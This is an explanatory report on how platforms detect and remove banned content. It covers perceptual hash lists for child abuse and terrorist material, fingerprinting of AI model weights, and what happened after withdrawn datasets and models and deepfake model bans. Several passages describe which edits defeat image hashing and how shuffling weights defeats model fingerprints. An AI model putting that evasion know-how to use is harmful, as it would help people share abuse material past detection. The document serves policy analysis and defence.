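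There are two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, depends on every bit of the file, so changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. It identifies exact copies very reliably but can't match altered ones. If someone saves a JPEG photo as a PNG, the picture looks the same but the hash no longer matches.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Facebook released one called PDQ in 2019. According to documentation on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, the program shrinks the image, turns it grey and smooths it to 64 by 64 points. It then measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark and produces a 256-bit hash, with a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

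To compare two images, the platform counts the bits that differ in their fingerprints. Unrelated images differ in about 128 of the 256 bits on average, and the PDQ documentation recommends treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. If someone uploads a recompressed copy of a listed photo that differs in 12 bits, the platform catches it. A copy that has been cropped and given a large caption might differ in 90 bits and get through, even though a person would recognise it at once.

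Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested how much editing PDQ can tolerate. They worked with the Australian Federal Police and used 225,887 abuse images from ten real investigations. They altered each image in several ways and counted a match at 30 bits or fewer:

| Change to the image | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Saved in another format | 99.96% still matched |
| Shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side | Nearly all still matched |
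| Short text added in a corner | The vast majority still matched |
| Large, solid logo added | Just over half no longer matched |
| Slightly cropped | Usually no match |
| Rotated by more than about 5 degrees | Usually no match |

A looser threshold would catch more edited copies, but also more innocent pictures. Dalins and colleagues tried storing extra hashes for flipped and rotated versions of each image. They would have needed a threshold of nearly 60 bits to catch cropped copies that way, which would have produced many more false matches. A site that checks a million uploads against three million hashes makes three trillion comparisons, so it would get many false matches even if each comparison were very unlikely to produce one.

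The risk of being caught may deter people more than the difficulty of getting past the check. A determined user might evade it easily, since cropping a photo takes seconds. But US companies must report child abuse images they become aware of, so someone who keeps trying different edits until one gets through may be sending evidence to the police.

### The lists of child abuse images

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft licenses free of charge, is the most widely used perceptual hash for abuse images. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, surveyed its 57 member companies for its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Of those members, 37 said they used PhotoDNA and 13 said they used PDQ. Many use more than one system.

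The largest shared list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US charity that receives companies' reports of child abuse material. By the end of 2025, it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Its analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its hash. Companies also contribute hashes of material they find, and Google had added more than 2.6 million, according to its *Transparency Report*.

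Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had 3,224,085 hashes on its list at the end of 2025, about 175,000 of them for videos. Its staff added 317,101 of the hashes that year, and 54 of its members subscribed to the list, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The IWF also exchanges data with the UK government's database of abuse images. The two charities' lists overlap because NCMEC's platform also offers the IWF's PhotoDNA hashes (the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*).

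It is harder to say how many uploads these lists have stopped, because NCMEC counts reports and files, not matches. Companies sent it 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. Only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos were unique, and the rest were repeats. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

These repeats show why a list of known material is useful, but also that people keep uploading the same files after years of matching, though perhaps to fewer places or with less success. The number of reports is a poor measure of how well matching works or how much people still share these files. More than 1.1 million of the 21.3 million reports in 2025 came from Amazon's checks of AI training data, not from people sharing images. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of companies' published figures, found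 that reports had grown steadily for a decade, largely because social media had gained users.

Matching files at upload is at least much faster than asking for removal afterwards. In 2025, NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices about material already online, and the images or videos took an average of 2.6 days to come down.

### The terrorism database

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four technology companies founded in 2017, runs a similar database for terrorist material. Only members can use it, and they supply the hashes. GIFCT (2025) reports that the database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, but these covered only about 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 documents. One video can have many hashes because it can have edited versions and the database accepts several kinds of hash.

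The forum had 33 members by then, and 24 services, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Dropbox, were using the database or connecting to it. Seven more companies, including TikTok, GitHub and Anthropic, joined in 2025 (GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026)).

Each member checks its own service for matches and decides under its own rules what to do about them, so a match does not automatically remove anything. GIFCT's description of the database gives no total number of matches, and GIFCT may not have one, since the members do the checking.

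### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast, and none reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, people had viewed it about 4,000 times, and somebody on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

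Facebook then hashed the original video so that its systems would detect similar ones. In the first 24 hours, it removed about 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload (Sonderby, 2019, *Update on New Zealand*). People had managed to post the other 300,000 or so.

Facebook explained in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) why its matching had missed so many copies of the attack video. It had found more than 800 visually distinct variants. A core group deliberately edited the video to evade detection and uploaded it again. Many other people evaded detection by accident, by filming a television or computer screen with a phone or recording their own screen. Websites looking for visitors also re-cut the footage, and television channels broadcast parts of it.

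Casual users therefore helped the determined ones a lot without meaning to. Someone who filmed the news to show a friend could make a copy as hard to match as an extremist's. Anyone could then share a new variant with a single click until Facebook found it and added its hash.

Facebook responded by adding variants to its list and by matching the soundtrack, which was often still recognisable when the picture had changed too much to match. It also shared the 800 or so variants through GIFCT's database, so other members did not have to find each one themselves. The number kept growing, and Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg later put it at 900, Pacific Media Watch reported. At the end of 2024, roughly 90,000 hashes in GIFCT's database, about 4 per cent of the total, still had the Christchurch label.

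Blocking 80 per cent of the copies probably spared a great many people from seeing the video, but that figure covers only copies that Facebook found. Nobody knows how many it missed, and Facebook did not report how many people watched the 300,000 that got through. Blocking 1.2 million uploads also doesn't mean that 1.2 million people gave up, since one person could try repeatedly or turn to another site.

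### New images, absent platforms and private messages

A hash list cannot catch an image that nobody has reported yet. This matters more now that people can make new abuse images with AI. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports about offenders who had possessed, made or tried to make such images. Each new image needs its own hash, and its maker can produce many more before that hash is on a list.

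Companies therefore also use classifiers, which are AI systems trained to recognise abuse in previously unseen images. Forty-one of the Tech Coalition's members used them on images in 2025, up from 13 in 2022. Classifiers are likely to make more mistakes than hash matching because they have to interpret what a picture shows. Some companies also share information about suspicious accounts, web addresses and behaviour through a programme called Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* says this contributed to more than 350,000 actions by platforms, though the platforms might have caught some of those cases anyway.

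Sharing hashes also depends on platforms choosing to take part. US law requires companies to report abuse images they know about, but not to look for them. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send reports to NCMEC, yet only 78 receive its hashes. Some of the others may have little use for them because they don't host pictures or already get hashes elsewhere. Still, just over 300 companies sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy guide, says detection varies widely between platforms.

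Hash sharing is particularly weak for video. Thirteen of the Tech Coalition's members had no video hashing in 2025, and the rest used several incompatible formats, so one company might be unable to use another's hashes. A joint project with NCMEC, Meta, Google and the child-safety group Thorn now computes hashes in the missing formats for videos NCMEC already has. It had processed more than 784,000 videos by the end of 2025.

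The UK has begun to make matching compulsory. Codes under its Online Safety Act require services to use it against abuse images, with more requirements for services that pose greater risks. The IWF has also built a tool, Image Intercept, for organisations that are not members (the IWF's *hashing insights*). These steps should reduce the number of services where offenders can share abuse images, but a site set up for that purpose has no reason to adopt matching unless it is forced to.

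When private messages are end-to-end encrypted, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read them, so the company that carries them can't hash the files they contain. In July 2026 the European Union restored a legal exemption that lets platforms voluntarily look for abuse images until April 2028, but the new version excludes certain encrypted communications, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

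Platforms that encrypt messages can still check a picture on the user's own phone before encrypting it. Apple announced a related plan in 2021 for photos being uploaded to its online storage, but dropped it after critics warned that governments could demand the same check for political material. Platforms can instead look for signs that don't depend on reading messages, such as unusual account activity. Thirty-four of the Tech Coalition's members said they identified suspicious behaviour in 2025. Those signs can lead platforms to an offender, but they don't stop a particular picture from being shared.

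### Mistakes, and who can find them

If one company bans a picture by mistake, the user can post it somewhere else, but dozens of services may remove it if its fingerprint goes on a shared list. Their staff may never look at the picture, since hash lists are meant to spare them from doing so.

NCMEC had its list audited in late 2023 by moderators from the outsourcing company Concentrix, who reviewed all 538,922 images and videos twice. They disagreed with NCMEC's classification or could not confirm it in 59 cases, about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the legal definition of child pornography, five were cartoons that also fell outside it, two would not play, and in two the moderators couldn't tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days, according to Concentrix (2024).

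NCMEC chose and hired the auditor, but the result is still strong evidence that the entries on that list were accurate at the time. The audit did not measure false matches, in which a platform mistakes an innocent picture for a banned one even though the list is correct. NCMEC now shares far more hashes than there were files in the audit, perhaps partly because one file can have several hashes.

GIFCT relies mainly on its members to correct one another. They can mark whether they agree with a hash's label and inclusion, but by the end of 2024 only about 2 per cent of hashes had any such feedback, nearly all of it favourable. Members probably respond to only a small and untypical selection of hashes, so their feedback is much weaker evidence of accuracy than an audit. GIFCT also asked researchers from START, a US consortium that studies terrorism, to review the database, and said it would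 act during 2025 on their recommendations about transparency and accuracy (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*).

Outsiders can do little to check these lists, because a hash doesn't show what picture it came from, only members can use GIFCT's database, and possessing the images behind the other lists is a crime in most places. They have to rely on the companies' own figures. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* found that about half the firms it examined published meaningful and reasonably accurate data, while the others published nothing or made serious errors.

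The abuse lists nonetheless have much wider support than the terrorism database, mainly because it is clearer what belongs on them. The IWF marks which of its hashes meet an Interpol standard for material that is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries. An image of a child being abused is illegal regardless of who posts it or what caption they add, so moderators can usually judge the file by itself, and a hash match gives them most of the information they need.

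Whether terrorist material should be banned depends much more on context. The same clip can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a crime or part of a news report on another. Facebook banned the Christchurch video even when people shared it to condemn the attack. That was understandable in an emergency, but as a general rule it would be bad for journalists and historians.

Countries and companies also disagree about who is a terrorist. GIFCT at first accepted only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which at the time meant al-Qaeda and Islamic State. It has since added attackers' own videos and manifestos, as well as links to where such material is hosted. The wider rules reduce the database's bias towards Islamist groups, but they require more judgement. About three-quarters of the hashes that have a behaviour label are labelled as glorifying terrorism, a category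 on which reasonable people can differ. Each member decides for itself how to treat a match, which helps with these disagreements but also means that a banned video may stay up on some of the services that have its hash.

### Could a host recognise a banned model?

Exact copies of a withdrawn model would be easy to catch. A host such as Hugging Face could compute a cryptographic hash of each weight file and refuse any that matched a shared list, whatever name or account it was uploaded under. A false match would be practically impossible.

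Anyone could also evade a list of hashes by changing one of the model's billions of numbers. Many people would do this unintentionally, like those who re-recorded the Christchurch video with their phones. Fine-tuning a model or merging it with another changes the file, and so does quantization, which compresses the weights so that the model can run on an ordinary computer. The list could include the most popular compressed versions, just as Facebook added variants of the video, but someone would have to find each one.

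An equivalent of a perceptual hash for model weights would have to stay similar when the weights change a little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes such a tool for text models. It samples some of the large tables that hold a model's weights, reading about half a million numbers from fixed positions in each. For a model of around 15 gigabytes, it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes, which takes about two minutes. Because fine-tuning usually changes the numbers only slightly, a derivative model's sample is still very similar to its parent's. A compressed version of Mistral-7B, a popular open-weight model, scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

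Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 derivative models whose publishers had documented where they came from. It identified the right parent out of eight candidates every time, and none of 107 comparisons between unrelated models produced a false match. It could also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model if it had the likely sources. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published proportions.

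These results are promising, but the test was very small. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent. At that rate, a host that compared all of Hugging Face's roughly 2.9 million repositories with one banned model would flag around 80,000 by mistake. The true rate may be far lower, but a host would want to confirm that before deleting anything automatically.

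The tool also has known weaknesses. It found no match for a model that its makers had expanded from 32 layers to 48. It also can't detect distillation, in which someone trains a new model to imitate a banned one's answers, because the two models have no weights in common to compare. A skilled person can also shuffle or rotate a model's weights so that it works as before but three of the tool's four tests fail. The fourth test uses mathematical properties that these changes don't affect. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) tested that approach on 55 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged, pruned and expanded ones, and found that it separated related from unrelated models better than the existing methods it was compared with.

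Even a perfect test of whether models are related would not tell a host what to delete. If someone has trained a general-purpose model to produce abuse images, harmless versions of the same original will look closely related to the banned one, so the host needs to know what the extra training added. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) addresses this problem for LoRA adaptors, small add-on files that change what an image model produces. It aims to determine whether someone trained an adaptor directly on child abuse images by examining only the adaptor and the original model, without generating any images. It does not cover merged models or adaptors that become harmful only in combination.

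There appears to be no shared list of banned models like those for images. Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool to settle disputes about who copied whose model, and GIFCT's database covers images, videos, documents and links, even though GitHub and Anthropic are now members. A shared list is clearly needed. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found copies on other sites for 41 per cent of the nearly 24,000 harmful image models they identified, and called for sites to share information about these models.

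A list of models would also lack the legal threat that helps make the abuse lists work. Someone who tries and fails to upload an abuse image may face a police investigation, whereas someone whose copy of a withdrawn voice cloner is refused will usually risk only losing an account. They can compress the file and try again. An exact-match list might still stop people who re-upload what they downloaded, but it would do little to stop anyone who modifies models as a hobby.

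## Do ordinary users drop a version that its maker has withdrawn?

Many users switch if the maker offers a replacement that works the same way, but this can take years. About one in ten downloads of Log4j, widely used free software, is still of a version with a dangerous flaw that its maintainers fixed in December 2021. When makers have deleted a dataset or an AI model without replacing it, many users have kept using copies, sometimes without knowing that the original had been withdrawn.

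Most ordinary users mean no harm, but if millions of them keep downloading a copy of a withdrawn version, it stays prominent and easy for a would-be abuser to find.

### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2019, the makers of two popular AI datasets took them offline after criticism of how researchers had collected and used pictures of people. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M was a collection of faces for training face recognition. Duke University's DukeMTMC was for testing software that tracks people from one camera to another.

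In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined 946 papers, including about a fifth of those that cited either withdrawn dataset or a derivative. The sampled papers from 2020, after both datasets were withdrawn, contained 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses in that year. Peng and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. But some of the work probably began before the withdrawals, so the figures don't show how many researchers knowingly chose a withdrawn dataset.

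The original MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public archives. Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, yet researchers used DukeMTMC more than MS-Celeb-1M. They didn't need the original, because two derived datasets with its images were still available. Princeton CITP counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets, and called the removal "only a cosmetic response". Researchers also have a reason to keep using an old test, since they can't easily compare a new method with earlier ones unless both use the same data.

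Neither maker clearly told users to stop using its dataset. The MS-Celeb-1M website ended up with only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the dataset because "the research challenge is over". DukeMTMC's web address stopped working. One of its creators apologised for breaking research ethics rules, but not through an official channel.

Deleting the MS-Celeb-1M site also removed the licence, which had banned people from passing the data on. Anyone who found a copy elsewhere could no longer check the official terms. The licence had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 GitHub projects that offered models trained on the data had licences permitting commercial use. Someone who downloaded one of those models could easily not have known that it was trained on a withdrawn dataset.

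Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using it in December 2022, compared with 21 in earlier research. But the later search was a Google search for the dataset's name, which would miss many projects, so the fall may not be real.

### Five years of Log4j

Log4j users, unlike the users of these datasets, had an official replacement. Programmers build Log4j into Java software to record what the software does. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The maintainers published a fix within days. The warning made news worldwide and reached more people than almost any other about software, and governments and companies rushed to install the fix.

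The old versions remained available, so download figures show how quickly people moved:

| Period | Share of Log4j downloads with the flaw |
| --- | --- |
| At disclosure, December 2021 | Over 99% |
| January 2022 | Nearly half |
| About a year after the fix | A quarter |
| 2025 | 13% |
| 2026 | Nearly 12% |
| Latest figure, December 2026 | 10.3% |

The figures for January 2022 and a year after the fix come from IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* and Cloud Wars. The 2025 figure, equal to about 40 million downloads, comes from *Unnecessary Risk* (2025), a report by the software security company Sonatype. *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the two most recent figures, also from Sonatype. In the latest count, 2.49 million of 24.3 million downloads had the flaw.

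About half the downloads had switched within weeks, but the switching then slowed sharply. The withdrawn version's share took roughly another four years to fall from a quarter to a tenth.

Sonatype points out that a download is not the same as an installation. Many companies' systems fetch a library again whenever they rebuild a program, so one neglected project can add many downloads, and a program that nobody rebuilds adds none. Other measures give different figures. In 2023 the security company Veracode found the original flaw in 2.8 per cent of the applications it examined that used Log4j (IT Pro's *Log4j*). In late 2024 Contrast Security, which monitors running software, found vulnerable versions in 12 per cent of Java applications (IT Pro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*). The companies have different customers, so these results don't show that the problem grew.

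Sonatype attributes the slow progress mostly to inertia. Programmers often "pin" a library, telling the computer to fetch one exact version every time, and then copy those instructions into new projects. The old version stays until someone edits the instructions, and often nobody is responsible for doing so. Security tools may warn about the flaw, but they produce so many warnings, with so little advice, that programmers learn to ignore them.

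Many programmers used Log4j only because another package they used relied on it, and they may have had to wait for that package's maintainers to update first. In December 2021 Google found 35,863 Java packages that used vulnerable versions of Log4j, about 8 per cent of those in Maven Central, the main public store of Java software (Paganini (2021), in *More than 35,000 Java packages impacted by Log4j flaw, Google warns*).

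Most of these people probably don't know they have the flawed version, so they are neither casual nor determined users of it. Friction, which normally discourages people from using something, here discourages them from giving it up. The fix was the same everywhere, yet in 2025 the vulnerable share ranged from 8 per cent in Brazil and France to 29 per cent in India, so circumstances also seem to matter a lot.

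### What happened after Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight image model from 2022 that the company Runway created. Its training data came from LAION-5B, a huge index of online pictures. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that the index contained links to child abuse images, and that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular model for making explicit pictures.

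LAION, the non-profit that made the index, withdrew it at once and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed. The cleaned version helped people training new models but did not change existing ones. The Stanford researcher David Thiel praised LAION's work and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

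Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, days after an outside researcher asked why it was still there. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model had over 6 million downloads in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. It did not mention abuse, so it gave users no more reason to stop than users of MS-Celeb-1M had received.

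Many users first noticed that their software had broken, because some tools looked up the model's settings on Runway's page. Nair posted advice for users of Diffusers, a programming library for running image models. People who still had the files saved from earlier use could carry on as before, and everyone else could work around the fault by adding one setting that pointed the program to a different model's page.

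By 7 September, a community account was offering the same model on Hugging Face, labelled "legacy deprecated". By November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for this copy. The site's listings normally count the last 30 days, so monthly downloads from the most obvious page had fallen by about 60 per cent. The removal may have caused little of that fall, because the model was three years old and had many competitors. ZXC172's page for another copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several generations out of date. Some former users of Runway's page may also have gone to other copies. Civitai, another site for sharing models, still had Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of its derivatives when Runway withdrew the model.

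Some people re-upload banned models to defeat the ban, but many who used these copies were probably just looking for a missing file. In 2025 a user, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the dead link for a licence problem and asked for access. Someone replied that the page no longer existed and gave the address of the community copy, so the user, who might have accepted a safer model, never heard of any reason to want one.

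### Replacing a model for everyone at once

A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to rely on users to drop a withdrawn version. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o protected even users who had never heard of the fault.

Every user of an open-weight model has to make the change themselves. Casper and colleagues add that these models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries. Someone may be using a compressed copy of a merged model without knowing which models were merged. Log4j's indirect users had the same problem, but it is harder to trace with models, because software usually comes with a list of the libraries it needs, while a derivative model may come with no record of the models it was built from.

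Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them on its own servers. That company can switch all its customers at once, as OpenAI did. A developer who persuades a few such companies to replace a model could therefore move many users who would never have seen the developer's announcement.

### What gets people to switch

People are more likely to accept a replacement if it does the old job at least as well and doesn't disrupt their other work. The makers of Commons Lang, another Java library, fixed a flaw in July 2025, but 99.88 per cent of the downloads Sonatype counted after that were of the old version. The fixed version works differently, so programmers would have to rewrite large parts of their own code to use it.

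In 2025 the vulnerable share was 58 per cent for the library JDOM and 13 per cent for Log4j, even though JDOM's fix was much simpler and had been available since 2021. JDOM's flaw is less serious, because it lets attackers crash a program rather than take control of it, and it received far less publicity. Those differences probably explain much of the gap, though nobody has tested this.

AI developers face a particular difficulty because making a model safer can mean removing something users like. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power behind Stable Diffusion 1.5, took sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0 to guard against child abuse images. The Decoder reported that part of the community accused it of censorship. Hugging Face was also recommending Safe Stable Diffusion, which suppresses inappropriate images. Yet version 1.5 was still the most popular image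 generator on Hugging Face when Runway removed it. Users have their own reason to switch if a new model also makes better pictures.

Default links can move people who would never choose to switch versions. The Cyentia Institute found that organisations patch Google and Microsoft products far faster than Linux or SAP ones, probably in part because much Google and Microsoft software updates itself. A model's developer can do something similar by putting a new version at the old address, so that tools that fetch the model by name get the replacement. Runway could no longer do this after it deleted its page, and the people who posted copies decided where its users went next. A replacement does not reach anyone who has pinned a particular version or already has the files. Changing a model without warning can also break work that depends on its exact output, which may lead people to pin the old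 version.

Warnings seem most useful when someone is about to download or run the old version. Sonatype recommends tools that automatically propose a safe version, and company systems that warn about or block versions with known flaws. Programmers could still get an exception if it had an end date and a named person responsible for it. Sonatype sells software for managing this problem and gives no figures for how well these measures work, but they address the causes it identified. Peng and colleagues similarly want a dataset's makers to get notices placed wherever copies or derivatives remain, and conferences to make authors check whether they used withdrawn data. A message in Diffusers that explained the withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and suggested another model would have reached people who saw only an error.

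Users may still be less willing to replace a misused AI model than companies were to update Log4j. Companies that updated Log4j were protecting themselves from attack, but someone who uses an image model to draw landscapes is in no danger from a stranger who uses it to make abuse images. The person drawing landscapes would have to take the trouble to replace the model for other people's benefit. People who use the model to make abuse images will not want a replacement that refuses to make them.

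## What happened when AI models and deepfake sites were taken down?

Copies of AI models have survived each of the best-known removals, although many ended up where a casual user would struggle to find them. When a leading deepfake pornography site closed in 2025, posting rose on three other sites. Nobody has measured whether any of these events led people to make fewer abusive images.

### The LLaMA leak

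In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. Because torrent users download files from one another, Meta had no single host it could ask to delete the weights. It sent takedown notices to sites including GitHub, which removed a project that helped people download the weights.

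The notices closed some routes to the weights, but the torrent kept working. Within about a week of the leak, a volunteer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use, even commercially. People who had failed to find the leaked weights could then get a better model from Meta, so the notices delayed them by a few months at most. Nobody counted how many people were delayed. In the notices, Meta also assumed that it owned a copyright in the weights, which are numbers set by a training process. No court appears to have decided whether such numbers can be copyrighted.

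### Civitai's rules on real people

Civitai is a US site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. Most of the models are adaptors (add-ons to a larger model), and many imitate one particular person. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times. In a narrower search, they found 1,884 models of real people on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

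Civitai banned explicit pictures of real people from its own pages but allowed models that could make them. Users could download these models and run them on their own computers, where Civitai could not control what they made.

Civitai first tightened its rules on depicting real people in August 2024, when it banned requests for them in the part of the site where users offer a reward to whoever makes the picture or model they want. The requests continued, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026), which examined 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for pictures or models of real people. Civitai's standard notice for such requests said that only "worksafe" images were allowed and told the person depicted how to ask for removal, but it was missing from 10 of the 24 openly sexual requests.

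Civitai tightened its content rules again on 23 April 2025, and in May it banned all models of real people. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would "significantly hamper" the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time.

The copying had already begun. Wang and colleagues tracked harmful image models on eight sites and found more new entries in April 2025 than in any other month. About 62 per cent of that month's entries were on an archive site that publishes no content rules, and 79 per cent of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April.

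Wang and colleagues describe this as a migration, which suggests that the models' makers left Civitai for somewhere more tolerant. But the number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Because so many entries arrived on one day, it looks more like somebody copied Civitai's listings in bulk, which wouldn't have required the makers to do anything.

### Five thousand copies on Hugging Face

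After announcing the May ban, Civitai gave uploaders a short grace period before it removed the models. Hundreds of users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many models as they could, and some shared software for re-uploading them in batches. By July 2025 they had put more than 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models.

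So roughly a tenth of the deleted models, or perhaps fewer, were back on a major public site within a couple of months. Others may have been on sites that 404 Media did not check, and many more were certainly on people's own computers. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) had independently counted 33,804 models of real people on Civitai that January. They point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that a ban does not remove files people have already downloaded.

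The re-uploaded models were much harder to find than the originals. Their uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not return them. People needed a separate website that matched the old Civitai pages to the new copies. Someone who knows about that website can find the copies without much trouble, but a teenager who has only heard that "there are AI models of her online" may never find it.

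Hugging Face could have blocked many of the exact copies at upload by checking their cryptographic hashes. Civitai identifies every model it hosts by such a hash, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models and their hashes. But Hugging Face's rules did not clearly forbid models of real people unless somebody used them for harassment or sexual content, and the company relied heavily on user reports.

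Hugging Face was also slow to act on those reports. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that some models that broke its rules stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Transformer followed up on accounts it had reported earlier and found that most still existed, although Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content (*Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*). In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that the site was still hosting tools for making sexual deepfakes (Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*).

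Leaving the accounts open may matter more than leaving up any one file. Before the ban, one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while about half of the 2,804 people who uploaded such models had shared only one. If uploading to Hugging Face is similarly uneven, closing a few accounts would remove many models, along with the uploaders most likely to replace them.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles like these reduce harm even when determined users get round them, partly because many people who make fake nude images are teenagers with little skill. But their evidence for the deterrent effect comes from piracy, where demoting or removing illegal links raised legal sales. Nobody has reported how many sexual images people made before and after Civitai's ban. The ban also did little for victims whose abuser is a classmate or former partner. Civitai probably never hosted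 ready-made models of these victims, and someone with a good home computer can make one from about 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes.

### How many banned models are still available?

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published the largest measurement so far. They searched eight sites for image models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one of the major sites prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. They used an AI model to sort the results, and it was right about 90 per cent of the time in a sample that two people checked.

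"Harmful" is a broad label here. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude content, much of which is legal in many countries, and 38 per cent imitated characters or other material that belongs to someone else. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, far fewer than the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai alone before the ban. The two teams searched differently, so the gap doesn't measure the ban's effect, but it suggests that people now advertise such models much less openly.

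Wang and colleagues report that 9,760 of the 23,947 models (40.76 per cent) were "mirrored" across sites. They counted every copy separately, so this is the share of entries that were copies, not the share of original models that had been copied. Most of the 9,760 came from the archive site, whose 8,318 entries are all copies. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 models (about 9 per cent) were labelled as coming from elsewhere. The true share is probably higher, because some sites don't label copies.

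The study found that 997 models were still accessible on the archive site after being banned from their original site. The abstract reports this as 11.99 per cent of the models, but that is a share of the 8,318 models on the archive site. It is about 4 per cent of all 23,947 models.

Neither percentage shows how often a banned model survives. Calculating that would require the total number of models Civitai banned, including those that left no trace, and the 997 are only the ones that survived. An entry on the archive also doesn't always mean a working file, since about three in ten entries had no direct download link.

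The archive is more like the pirate link sites than Megaupload, because it is mostly an index and its main store of saved files is on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of these files to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore break many of the archive's links without the archive's cooperation, but it would first have to find the files, and four-fifths of the repositories had no description or an empty one.

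People can also use these models without downloading them, through commercial services that run image models for customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models on two such services, and more than a third of those had come from the archive. Deleting a model from Civitai does not remove it from these services, but they are businesses that can check what they offer, so they should be easier to persuade than hundreds of anonymous uploaders.

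### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum for the same kind of material. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images on request. On 5 May, two weeks before President Trump signed the Act, MrDeepfakes closed, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. The timing suggests a connection with the Act, though nobody has confirmed one.

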